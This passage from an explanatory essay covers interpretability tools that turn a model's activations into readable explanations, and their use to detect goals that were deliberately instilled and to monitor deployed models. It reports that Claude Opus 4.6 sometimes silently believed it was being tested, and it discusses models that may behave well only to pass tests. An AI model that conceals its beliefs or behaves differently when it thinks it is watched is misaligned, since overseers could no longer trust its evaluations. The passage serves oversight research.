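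This leaves the same gap as the poker programs. If one copy wrote "charger" whenever the activation concerned the door, and the other read "charger" as "door", the reconstruction would be just as good. Starting from copies of the model under study favors the ordinary meanings of words, but the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful explanations.

Tests with a known answer are therefore especially valuable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a model that researchers have deliberately misaligned. Agents with access to the explanations outperformed the baselines, and could succeed even without the model's training data. This is good evidence that the explanations contain information about what training instilled in a model, at least when researchers instilled it on purpose.

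Researchers have sometimes also edited an explanation and found that the model's output changed, much as an engineer might change the planner's stored target. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, which reviews the method, treats these edits as causal evidence in specific examples, but warns that explanations can contain false claims and can vary with the layer of the network that researchers examine. According to Lindsey, Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools on its deployed models, but the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defense.

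Rajcic and Søgaard object that any method of reading goals from the inside depends on what the internal states mean. Even accurate readings would not always settle which goal a model has. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, explanations of its internal states showed that it sometimes believed, without saying so, that someone was testing it. A model with this belief might behave well because it wants to pass the test or because it wants to behave well anyway. To tell which, researchers would have to find out how it behaves when it believes that nobody is testing it.
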